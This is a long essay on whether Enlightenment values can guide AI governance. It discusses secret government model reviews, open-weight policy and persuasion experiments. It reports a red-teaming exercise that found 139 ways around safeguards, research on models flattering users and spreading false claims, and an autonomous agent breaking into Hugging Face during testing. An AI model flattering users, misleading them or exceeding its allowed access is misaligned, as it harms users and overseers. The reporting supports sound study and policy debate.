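In December VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not establish why officials kept it hidden. He still judged it good governance. He may be right, but he did not identify the models or give the reasons for rejecting them, so his readers cannot tell whether the refusals were wise, mistaken or vindictive.

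Secret rules also favour companies that have seen them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a fear that customers will avoid open models because the government has not reviewed them.

An older case shows that officials may withhold results for reasons unrelated to safety. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to make AI products misbehave, an exercise known as red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers chose the testers from the 30 best performers in an online contest, which was open to any adult living in the United States and drew 457 people. The testers tried out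 office software and other products that four companies had volunteered, and assessed whether a government list of AI risks was a useful guide.

The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Meta's Llama model would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The government never published the finished report. People familiar with it told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee of NIST, the standards agency involved, said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment, so the explanation for withholding the report rests on mostly anonymous sources. In July 2025 the Trump administration's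 AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

There are serious reasons to keep some safety tests and their results confidential. A list of 139 ways around safeguards could help people misuse the models until the companies have fixed the flaws. Tests also lose their value when developers can see them, because a model may learn the answers in training without becoming safer. Under a voluntary scheme, a company worried about its trade secrets can refuse to take part. Some tests also draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which is one reason the sponsor of the congressional bill thinks private testers cannot replace the NSA.

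These reasons justify hiding particular results and test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules. A tax office doesn't disclose which returns it will audit, but anyone can read the tax code. These reasons are also weak grounds for withholding the red-teaming testers' finding that some of the official risk categories were too vague to use, because attackers would have gained nothing from learning that.

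Kant suggested a test for such cases in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is incompatible with being made public. A government that keeps a model's weaknesses secret can pass, since it can announce that it does so and why. A government that calls a review voluntary while privately rejecting models would have more difficulty passing, because the arrangement seems to depend on people not knowing about it.

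Where secrecy is justified, someone can still examine the evidence on the public's behalf, as parliamentary committees do for intelligence agencies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of 2026. Amodei wants the law to provide for evaluators who have the same access as a company's own employees. These would be improvements, but an auditor the company pays and can dismiss gives weaker assurance than one a regulator appoints. An auditor's right to publish also matters, as METR found when Anthropic cut key evidence from its public assessment.

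The objection about private knowledge thus identifies a condition for useful criticism that governments and companies could meet but mostly have not. Even with good inspectors, citizens would have to rely on someone else's word. But Kant condemned people for relying on guardians when they could have judged for themselves, which doesn't apply here because no ordinary citizen can test an unreleased model. Relying on inspectors is reasonable if there are several, they may disagree in public, and voters can remove the officials who appoint them.

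### Results that nobody has digested

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

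That leaves about 400 papers for people to check. Two researchers spent about a month confirming an Anthropic model's attack on a cipher. At that rate, they would need more than 30 years to check all the papers. Most of the papers are probably easier to check than the attack, and thousands of mathematicians could share the task, but they would have to put aside their own work.

The worry about public reasoning runs as follows.

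1. Enlightened people accept a claim because they can examine the reasons for it.
2. AI now produces some results faster than anyone can examine the reasons.
3. People will use those results anyway, because they are useful.
4. So people will once again be accepting claims on authority.

The Fields medallists had raised a similar concern less than a month before the release. In their declaration, they accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from textbooks. The medallists fear that a flood of rushed solutions will disrupt this process. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, expressed the underlying view in 1994: "What we are producing is human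 understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026).

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested. For example, the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. He expects people to treat machine proofs the same way and to choose which ones are worth understanding. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should look at their own profession, which has long hired and promoted people for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

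Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but his point about the simple groups is sound. Still, the people who wrote the parts of that proof understood them and could answer a doubtful reader's questions, while at first there may be nobody who understands a machine proof well enough to do that.

### Does a machine-checked proof count as a reason?

A program such as Lean offers another kind of assurance. A person or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

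Checking a proof by computer can be more reliable than human judgement. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade writing a version that computers could check, and finished it in 2014.

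Machine checking also suits the Enlightenment's suspicion of authority. Nobody has to trust OpenAI or the referees, because anyone with a computer can rerun the check. A public Lean file is therefore the kind of standing invitation to find errors that Mill valued in science.

A person still needs to confirm that the formal theorem means what it seems to mean. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing any number by zero gives zero, a convenient convention that could mislead a careless reader. Reading the statement is usually much faster than reading the proof, but it takes expertise.

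A machine-checked proof gives people an excellent reason to believe that a theorem is true, but it may do nothing to show them why. That is enough for an engineer who needs a formula. But a student who wants to solve the next problem needs to understand why, and so does a society that wants some of its members to be able to notice when AI is heading in a bad direction. Premise 4 is therefore false for much of mathematics, although the medallists' complaint is still valid.

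Public policy has no equivalent of Lean. If an AI system recommended flooding the village to build the dam, no kernel could confirm that the electricity was worth the villagers' homes. The villagers would be entitled to reasons they could dispute, and the system's good record in mathematics would not be such a reason. Officials who adopted such advice without being able to explain it really would be governing by authority. But they can refuse to adopt it, and a legislature could require any official who acts on a machine's recommendation to give their own reasons and answer for them.

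### Kissinger and Bell on human judgement

A different objection concerns the people who do the reasoning.

1. Public debate finds errors only if citizens weigh reasons for themselves.
2. Citizens increasingly form their opinions with the help of AI.
3. AI tends to replace their judgement, flatter it or steer it.
4. So as AI spreads, public debate will become worse at finding errors, including errors about AI.

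Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, made an early version of this argument in a magazine essay, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He argued that printing had made the Age of Reason possible by letting individual insight and scientific knowledge displace religious doctrine, and that computers were now undoing that change. He thought the internet had already accustomed people to retrieving information instead of thinking about it. He feared that AI would produce results nobody intended, change human thought and values even when it worked as intended, and reach correct conclusions without being able to explain them.

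Kissinger offered these as concerns and gave little evidence for them. In 2021 he published a book on AI with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* is a review of the book by the lawyer Marc Rotenberg in Issues in Science and Technology. Rotenberg complained that Kissinger's warnings of 2018 had given way to a belief that AI's advance was inevitable. The book used Kant's account of the limits of human knowledge to prepare readers for machines that perceive what people cannot. Rotenberg replied with Kant's essay on enlightenment, and doubted that Kant, who told people to use their own understanding, would welcome rule by opaque machines. On this view, Kissinger's prediction becomes a question of policy, because governments can demand explanations and refuse systems that cannot supply them.

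The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* was more dismissive, accusing Kissinger and Schmidt of believing the industry's hype and pointing to self-driving cars that could not cope with Brooklyn traffic. Models have since become so capable that this criticism is much weaker. But the article also quotes a computer scientist who feared that people would hand over important reasoning to machines that were unfit for it. That can happen with very capable machines too, if someone who admires a model's mathematics lets it decide what is fair. Palfrey has a similar fear. He thinks the internet gave people more information than they could handle, whereas AI lets them hand over the analysis.

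The historian David Bell made a narrower argument in *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (The New York Times, 2025). He wrote that readers of a serious book face its questions and put their convictions at risk. Many Enlightenment writers chose dialogues and puzzling stories so that readers would have to reach their own conclusions. With a chatbot, the user asks the questions. In Bell's experience, ChatGPT often praised a question and never told him it was the wrong one to ask. He blamed commercial incentives, because internet products make money by giving people more of what they already like.

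Later research supports part of this. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers more highly. Users' preferences can thus push companies towards flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering.

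Bell is unfair to chatbots in one way, because he compares them with the best books. A reader in 1760 could also buy a pamphlet that confirmed all his prejudices. Several experiments have shown that chatbots can challenge people very effectively.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the most encouraging of these experiments in Science in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with some participants, responding to the evidence they had given, and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest. Among participants whose theory was challenged, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker examined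 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

This counts against the idea that evidence can't change people's minds, and against a strong reading of Bell. But the researchers had told the model to argue back, which fits Bell's remark that he would have to ask to be challenged. People who are sure of a conspiracy theory seldom ask for that.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues then published a much larger study of political persuasion, also in Science, in 2025. It covered 19 models, 707 issues and almost 77,000 British adults. Participants talked to a model that argued for a political statement, then rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. Roughly 40% of the conversations'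 effect remained a month later.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, made little difference. The most effective strategy was to pack the conversation with factual claims. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average.

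The same methods made the models less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The models do not seem to have persuaded people by being inaccurate, since telling a model to mislead them did not make it clearly more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. Participants were responding to what looked like evidence, as Mill would have wanted, but about a third of it was wrong and they had no easy way to notice.

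The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have the conversation. Outside a study, most people would end the chat, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary life. But the effects also extend to well-known issues. In a companion study in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and in Canada and Poland the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

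In early 2026, Costello and several colleagues followed up the conspiracy study with *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers told to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and the ordinary version raised belief almost as much. Participants also liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy. But a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory.

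Mill hoped that open discussion would favor truth over time. In these experiments, it did so only when someone had told the model to be accurate. Whether a model favors truth depends on how companies train and instruct it, and outsiders can measure this by repeating such tests on each new release. Because chatbot companies have an interest in AI policy, a useful test would compare how each company's model argues for and against regulating that company.

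### AI as a mediator

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use AI to improve discussion. Their system, the Habermas Machine, was named after the philosopher and described in Science in 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research, mostly in groups of about five.

1. Each member of a group privately wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
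2. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the most widely acceptable statements.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and judged them clearer and fairer. The groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly, with a group of about 200 people whose makeup resembled the British population's.

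A 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were other members of the public with an incentive to do well, not professionals. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. Participants also never spoke to one another, so this was not the real discussion that Habermas wanted. A machine, rather than the participants, guessed what others would accept, although it then asked people whether its guesses were correct.

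In the experiments, conversations with the same kind of model persuaded some people to drop conspiracy theories and others to believe them, and the same kind of model also helped strangers find a position they could share. These results do not show that AI must corrupt public debate. Premise 3 is true of some systems under some instructions. If most people relied on a few models, though, their judgments would lose the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, and one bad instruction could mislead millions of them in the same direction.

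### Remedies that get in each other's way

The four objections show that public reasoning about AI needs more than freedom of speech. It also needs institutions that mostly do not yet exist. But an authority would not necessarily do better without debate, because officials who decide in private also have to keep up with AI, understand its results and resist its flattery, and fewer people will notice when they fail.

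Those institutions would be hard to combine. A citizens' council can deliberate ahead of events only if its members know roughly what is coming, but the evidence is in unreleased models that they may not see. Giving mathematicians time to digest new results slows decisions. A mediating machine could help thousands of people deliberate in an afternoon, but they would be relying on AI to summarise an argument about AI. Letting opponents choose different models and publish the instructions they used would partly solve this last problem. Access to evidence is harder, because companies and agencies would have to give up control over what outsiders can see, and in December 2026 nobody could make them do so quickly.

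## Whether the principles settle any specific policy

Even if citizens could examine unreleased AI models and had time to discuss what they found, they would still have to choose a policy. People who agree about open inquiry, fallibilism and broad consultation often choose very different policies. A critic can therefore accept all three values and still object that they do not determine which policy a society should choose.

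### The objection and its sources

Principles underdetermine a policy when they and the agreed facts are consistent with two or more incompatible policies. The objection has four steps when applied to AI.

1. Open inquiry, fallibilism and broad consultation, together with the agreed facts about AI, are consistent with several incompatible policies.
2. So anyone who argues from these values to one policy must add an auxiliary premise, meaning a further factual or moral assumption.
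3. People who share the values disagree about which auxiliary premises are true.
4. So the values do not settle which policy is right.

The values might still be sound, and they might still be useful for something other than choosing a policy.

Vague language is part of the trouble. Some campaigners want to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether that would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to speed up a training program, or only an agent that runs the experiments and picks the best results. Without an enforceable definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Lawmakers can replace a vague word with a number, but the values don't determine which number. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a US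 Senate bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the government has a way to review them. The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training above 10^24. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations under the bill but not under the treaty, though both have the same purpose.

The three values can also conflict, and they include no rule for ranking them. A researcher who doubts a company's claims about its model would want the weights, and open inquiry is a reason to release them. But nobody could recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous, so fallibilism is a reason to withhold them. The public, if consulted, might vote against letting her see them at all.

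People who define their terms and rank their values in the same way may still disagree about the facts. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth $10 billion but might enable a disaster costing $10 trillion. Publication does more good than harm on average only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1%. If one person puts that chance at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, only the first should support publication.

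### Moonshot's open model

These difficulties combine in a recent release. The Beijing company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

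| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Supporters and critics of the release can both cite the same table accurately. A supporter can point out that the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, and that criminals could already get a better tool from DeepSeek. A critic can reply that the released model solves nearly two and a half times as many tasks as its predecessor, and that the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

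Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. This does limit what it can release, but it would still let open models become as good at attacks as the best closed ones, whose makers can at least choose their customers. The cuts to Kimi's hacking ability may not last, either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it cheaply on new material, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident.

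Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Defenders can use the closed models during that time to find and fix flaws. That is often long enough to patch software, but much too short to replace old cryptography.

### Four policies from the same values

A government could let developers publish model weights whenever they like. Outsiders could then test a company's claims for themselves, which is the purpose of open inquiry. Fallibilism also favours release, since no company can know in advance who will put a model to the best use. People anywhere could also adapt the model without its maker's permission, which would give more of them a say in what AI does. But these reasons justify release only if open weights help defenders more than attackers, even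 counting the worst cases. Moonshot makes roughly this claim when it argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Under staged access, a developer gives the model to selected users and widens the group as it learns more. The early users can publish criticisms, the developer can still change its mind, and the group can include people from many fields. The extra premise is that such a trial would show whether full release is safe.

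People who accept that premise still disagree about the details. Özcan and colleagues would keep a model closed until there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish open models on a predictable schedule, provided each passes an independent evaluation. In return, the companies would get antitrust protection so they could cooperate on security. A trial must also last long enough to be useful. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, it planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). That left at most 11 days for a warning to change the decision.

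Licensing would require a regulator's approval before any release. Critics could examine the evidence a developer submitted, the regulator could catch the developer's mistakes, and the law could provide for public hearings. The case for licensing rests on the premise that a regulator would judge the danger more reliably than a developer that profits from the release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares several bills before the US Congress. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model and rely on independent organisations to test it, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further by requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter, with a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal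 Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Finally, a government could forbid anyone to publish the weights of the most capable models. Open inquiry would protect people who argued against the ban, but it does not include a freedom to distribute every product. Tests may have missed a danger that nobody could undo after publication, and people all over the world would bear the risk without agreeing to it. The case for the ban depends on the premise that a single misuse could do so much damage that no benefit would justify the risk.

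Even someone who is very worried about AI can reject that premise. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) opposes adding a ban on open weights, arguing that today's open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves. Its writer wants all frontier development to stop, and discloses working for a company that serves open models. MeriTalk describes a narrower bill that would keep only Chinese-made open models off American government devices. Supporters of that bill need a different premise, that the danger depends on who made the model.

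| Policy | Open inquiry | Fallibilism | Broad consultation | Auxiliary premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Outsiders can test the maker's claims | Nobody knows who will use a model best | People anywhere can adapt it | Open weights help defenders more than attackers, even in the worst cases |
| Staged access | Early users can publish criticisms | The developer can still change course | Early users can come from many fields | A trial would show whether full release is safe |
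| Licensing | Critics can examine the application | A regulator can catch the developer's mistakes | The law can provide for hearings | A regulator would judge the danger better than the developer |
| Ban | Opponents can argue against it | Tests may miss a danger that nobody can undo | Strangers would bear the risk without agreeing | One misuse could outweigh every benefit |

All twelve statements in the middle columns could be true at once, so they cannot explain why anyone would choose one policy over another. The premises in the last column cannot all be true. For example, if one misuse could outweigh every benefit, then open weights do not help defenders more than attackers in the worst cases. Even an autocrat who despised public debate could adopt any of the four policies for the reason in the last column, as long as he wanted to avoid a wave of computer crime. Someone might instead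 choose a policy by ranking open inquiry far above the other values, but that moral ranking is also an auxiliary premise.

### Medicine, maize and the limits of evidence

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, made a related complaint in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) about the many lists of AI principles that companies and governments publish. He observed that these lists resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, such as doing no harm and respecting patients' autonomy. General principles work tolerably well in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, belong to an old profession with settled norms, have tested ways of putting principles into practice and can lose their licences. These conditions were much weaker in AI development. Mittelstadt also thought that agreement on a word such as "fairness" hid political disagreement about its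 meaning.

Since 2019, governments have passed laws about frontier AI, and researchers have developed better methods for testing it. But AI developers still have no shared aim like a doctor's. A doctor's main duty is to her patient, whereas a developer answers to investors and customers, who usually don't include the victims of a cyberattack.

Even if the auxiliary premises are mostly factual, research may not help people agree on them. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that the world is complicated enough for each side in a dispute to find sound research that supports it, so more research gives both sides more to cite. When scientists disagreed over whether genes from genetically modified maize had spread to native varieties in Mexico, for example, ecologists and molecular biologists tended to take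 different sides, partly because their disciplines taught them to look for different things. Sarewitz proposed that people first argue openly about values, agree on what they want, and then ask scientists for help.

Sarewitz's argument is plausible for open weights. Security researchers can measure how well a model attacks software, economists can measure what small companies save by using it, and neither result refutes the other. But it is weaker when people already want roughly the same thing. The biologists who feared gene splicing in 1974 mostly wanted to continue their work without causing an epidemic, and later experience persuaded most of them that they could.

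His remedy also suggests how to make AI research more useful. A parliament could ban the publication of any model that gives an untrained person more than a set amount of help in making a biological weapon. Setting that amount would be a political choice, but researchers could then test models against it, and both sides would know in advance which results would rule out publication.

### Can reason choose ends?

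Some philosophers think the problem is much deeper than a few missing premises. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers exiled in America, wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) during the Second World War. They argued that the Enlightenment had tried to free people from fear by giving them mastery over nature, and had come to treat reason as a tool for finding efficient means to any end. Among other examples, they cited the Marquis de Sade's fictional criminals, who plan their cruelties with perfect logic. They credited Sade with showing openly that this kind of reason offers no basic argument against murder.

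The Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained the failure differently in *After Virtue* (1981).

1. Older moral thinking, which came largely from Aristotle, described people as they are and as they would be if they fulfilled their purpose. Moral rules told them how to get from one to the other.
2. Enlightenment thinkers gave up the idea that human beings have a purpose, but kept many of the rules.
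3. Without a purpose, facts about human nature cannot show why anyone should follow the rules.
4. So the Enlightenment's attempt to justify morality by reason had to fail, and modern moral arguments go on without end because each side starts from premises the other has no reason to accept.

MacIntyre explained the role of purpose with the example of a watch: if it keeps bad time, it follows that it is a bad watch, because everyone knows what a watch is for. On his view, someone who values the freedom to use any tool and someone who values protecting strangers from risk could argue forever about Kimi's weights without either making a logical mistake.

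Kant would have denied that reason only finds means to ends. He thought it requires people to act on principles that everyone could follow, and never to treat a person merely as a means. MacIntyre replied that the first requirement is too easy to meet, since everyone could follow the rule "Always eat mussels on Mondays in March". That is a fair criticism of the requirement as a way of generating morality, but it does little to weaken the rule against treating people merely as means, which would be enough to condemn Sade's criminals.

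The objection also explains fewer disputes about AI than one might expect. Alexander and Pinker both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about what threatens it. The two groups in the 2023 forecasting project likewise differed mainly in what they expected to happen. Where people do have different ends, MacIntyre recommended communities with a shared tradition of virtues. That may help the members of such a community, but an American can download a model published by a company in Beijing, and no single tradition covers both. People from different traditions would still need a way to decide together.

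Horkheimer and Adorno wanted to preserve the Enlightenment because they thought freedom depended on it, and they hoped people could learn to question its aims. Their warning applies directly to AI testing, because a better way to measure how well a model breaks into computers is equally useful to a company that wants to remove the ability and to an army that wants more of it.

### Making a principle more specific

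A defender of Enlightenment values can reply that every general principle has this problem. "Do not harm patients" doesn't tell a surgeon whether to operate, but people don't conclude that medical ethics is empty. In a 1990 article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, the American philosopher Henry Richardson thought that people rarely deduce an answer from a principle, and that weighing principles by intuition leaves nothing for a critic to examine. He proposed making the principle more specific by adding who must do what, when, how and why. Anyone who obeys the narrower version should still be obeying the original, and the new version should fit with everything else that the person specifying it believes on reflection.

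Open inquiry could become more specific in stages:

1. People should be free to examine claims about AI.
2. A developer should publish its evidence that a model is safe to release.
3. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should publish how well the model carries out cyberattacks, but not methods that would let a reader repeat them.

The last version is precise enough to apply. Moonshot largely met it by publishing its scores, although nobody outside the company had verified them. A critic might therefore propose a fourth version that requires outside testing, and Moonshot would have to explain what was wrong with it. The auxiliary premises remain, but each now comes with a reason that someone can dispute.

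People who share a principle may still disagree after making it specific. Fallibilism can become a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread group wanted, or on regulators, as More wanted, and each rule may be fully consistent with its supporters' other beliefs.

A precise rule can also fail to cover the dangers it was meant to address. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the US government order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might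 not have applied to it. A shutdown order would also do little to stop a model with open weights, because thousands of people might have copies.

### Rules about how to decide

Another reply is that the values were meant to govern how a society chooses its policies, not to select one, just as the rules of a fair trial don't determine the verdict. Ball seems to have meant something like this when he called the Enlightenment virtues a starting point.

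This answers the complaint that the values are useless, but equally open procedures can lead to different results. Suppose a citizens' assembly has to choose among free release, staged access and a ban, and its members are split into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists about open models | Free release | Staged access | Ban |
| Cautious members | Staged access | Ban | Free release |
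| Members who fear powerful companies | Ban | Free release | Staged access |

Members of the last group would rather nobody had the most powerful models, but if anyone has them, they want everyone to have them. Two-thirds of the assembly then prefer free release to staged access, two-thirds prefer staged access to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to free release. Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century. If the chair first puts free release against staged access and then the winner against a ban, the ban wins. If she starts with the ban against free release, staged access wins, and if she starts with staged access against the ban, free release wins.

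Even if everyone in the assembly has spoken freely, admitted that they could be wrong and listened to the rest, the chair's order of voting still decides the outcome. Many real assemblies have no such cycle, and discussion can persuade some members to change their rankings. But when a cycle occurs, someone needs a reason for choosing one order over another, and the three values don't provide one.

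### What the values rule out

Even where the principles don't settle which policy to adopt, they may rule some out. In May 2024, for example, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the demand and released former employees from their promises.

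Even if nobody has to sign such contracts, the people who would have heard the criticism never agreed to them, and Mill thought that silencing people harms their potential listeners more than the speakers. Kant's officer, who may criticise the army in print, also closely resembles an AI company's employee. Open inquiry therefore rules out a blanket ban on criticism, but not a promise to keep a weapon recipe or a customer's data secret.

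Withheld evidence about risk is a less clear case, because some of it would help attackers. But the American government's voluntary scheme for reviewing models lets much more than that stay secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither officials nor companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose whether a company took part. A company might reasonably hide a review before launch so that rivals do not learn its plans. It is hard to think of a safety reason to hide the review permanently, since a criminal gains almost nothing from learning that somebody once tested a model. Enlightenment values count strongly against that permanent secrecy, but they do not settle how much of each result to publish.

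The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a test of how Enlightenment values apply to a government order. The Commerce Department imposed them by private letter on 12 June. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the government gave the company no specific details of its concern, only spoken evidence of a possible way around one safeguard. Anthropic replied that it agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A Pentagon official answered on social media that some things matter more than company revenue.

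Anthropic later gave a fuller explanation, attributing the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards of one of the models (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Officials lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to initially limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved.

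The values do not show that the order was wrong. A detailed public explanation on 12 June might have taught attackers how to get past the safeguard. But the government could have announced that it was responding to a reported weakness and would explain more once the company had fixed it. Kant allowed temporary restrictions as long as people could criticise them, and people have difficulty criticising an order when they don't know its purpose. He did not say how long a government may withhold its reasons.

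American administrative law has long required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose what a court would need to review a decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that officials cannot be held accountable for actions that nobody can understand or trace to them. But he also describes how slow the process can be. When the government revised its limit on fine-particle pollution, it took three years to change one number, handled 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. An AI model would be obsolete by the end of a review that long. So even a requirement to give reasons can't settle a policy without a further judgment about how much delay an explanation is worth.

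Enlightenment values rule out bad versions of each policy on open weights more readily than they rule out any of the policies entirely. They count against a ban that people may not criticise, licensing by secret criteria, staged access for a secret list of partners, and free release by a company that hides its own test results. A government could correct all of these faults and still have to choose among the four policies.

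### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these exclusions into rules. California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act covers a similar group. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

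| Measure | Disclosure | Whistleblowers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety plan, publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days | Staff who work on serious risks may report them to state or federal authorities without retaliation, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel | In force since January 2026 |
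| RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No special protection, though the state's general labour law covers some reports of danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
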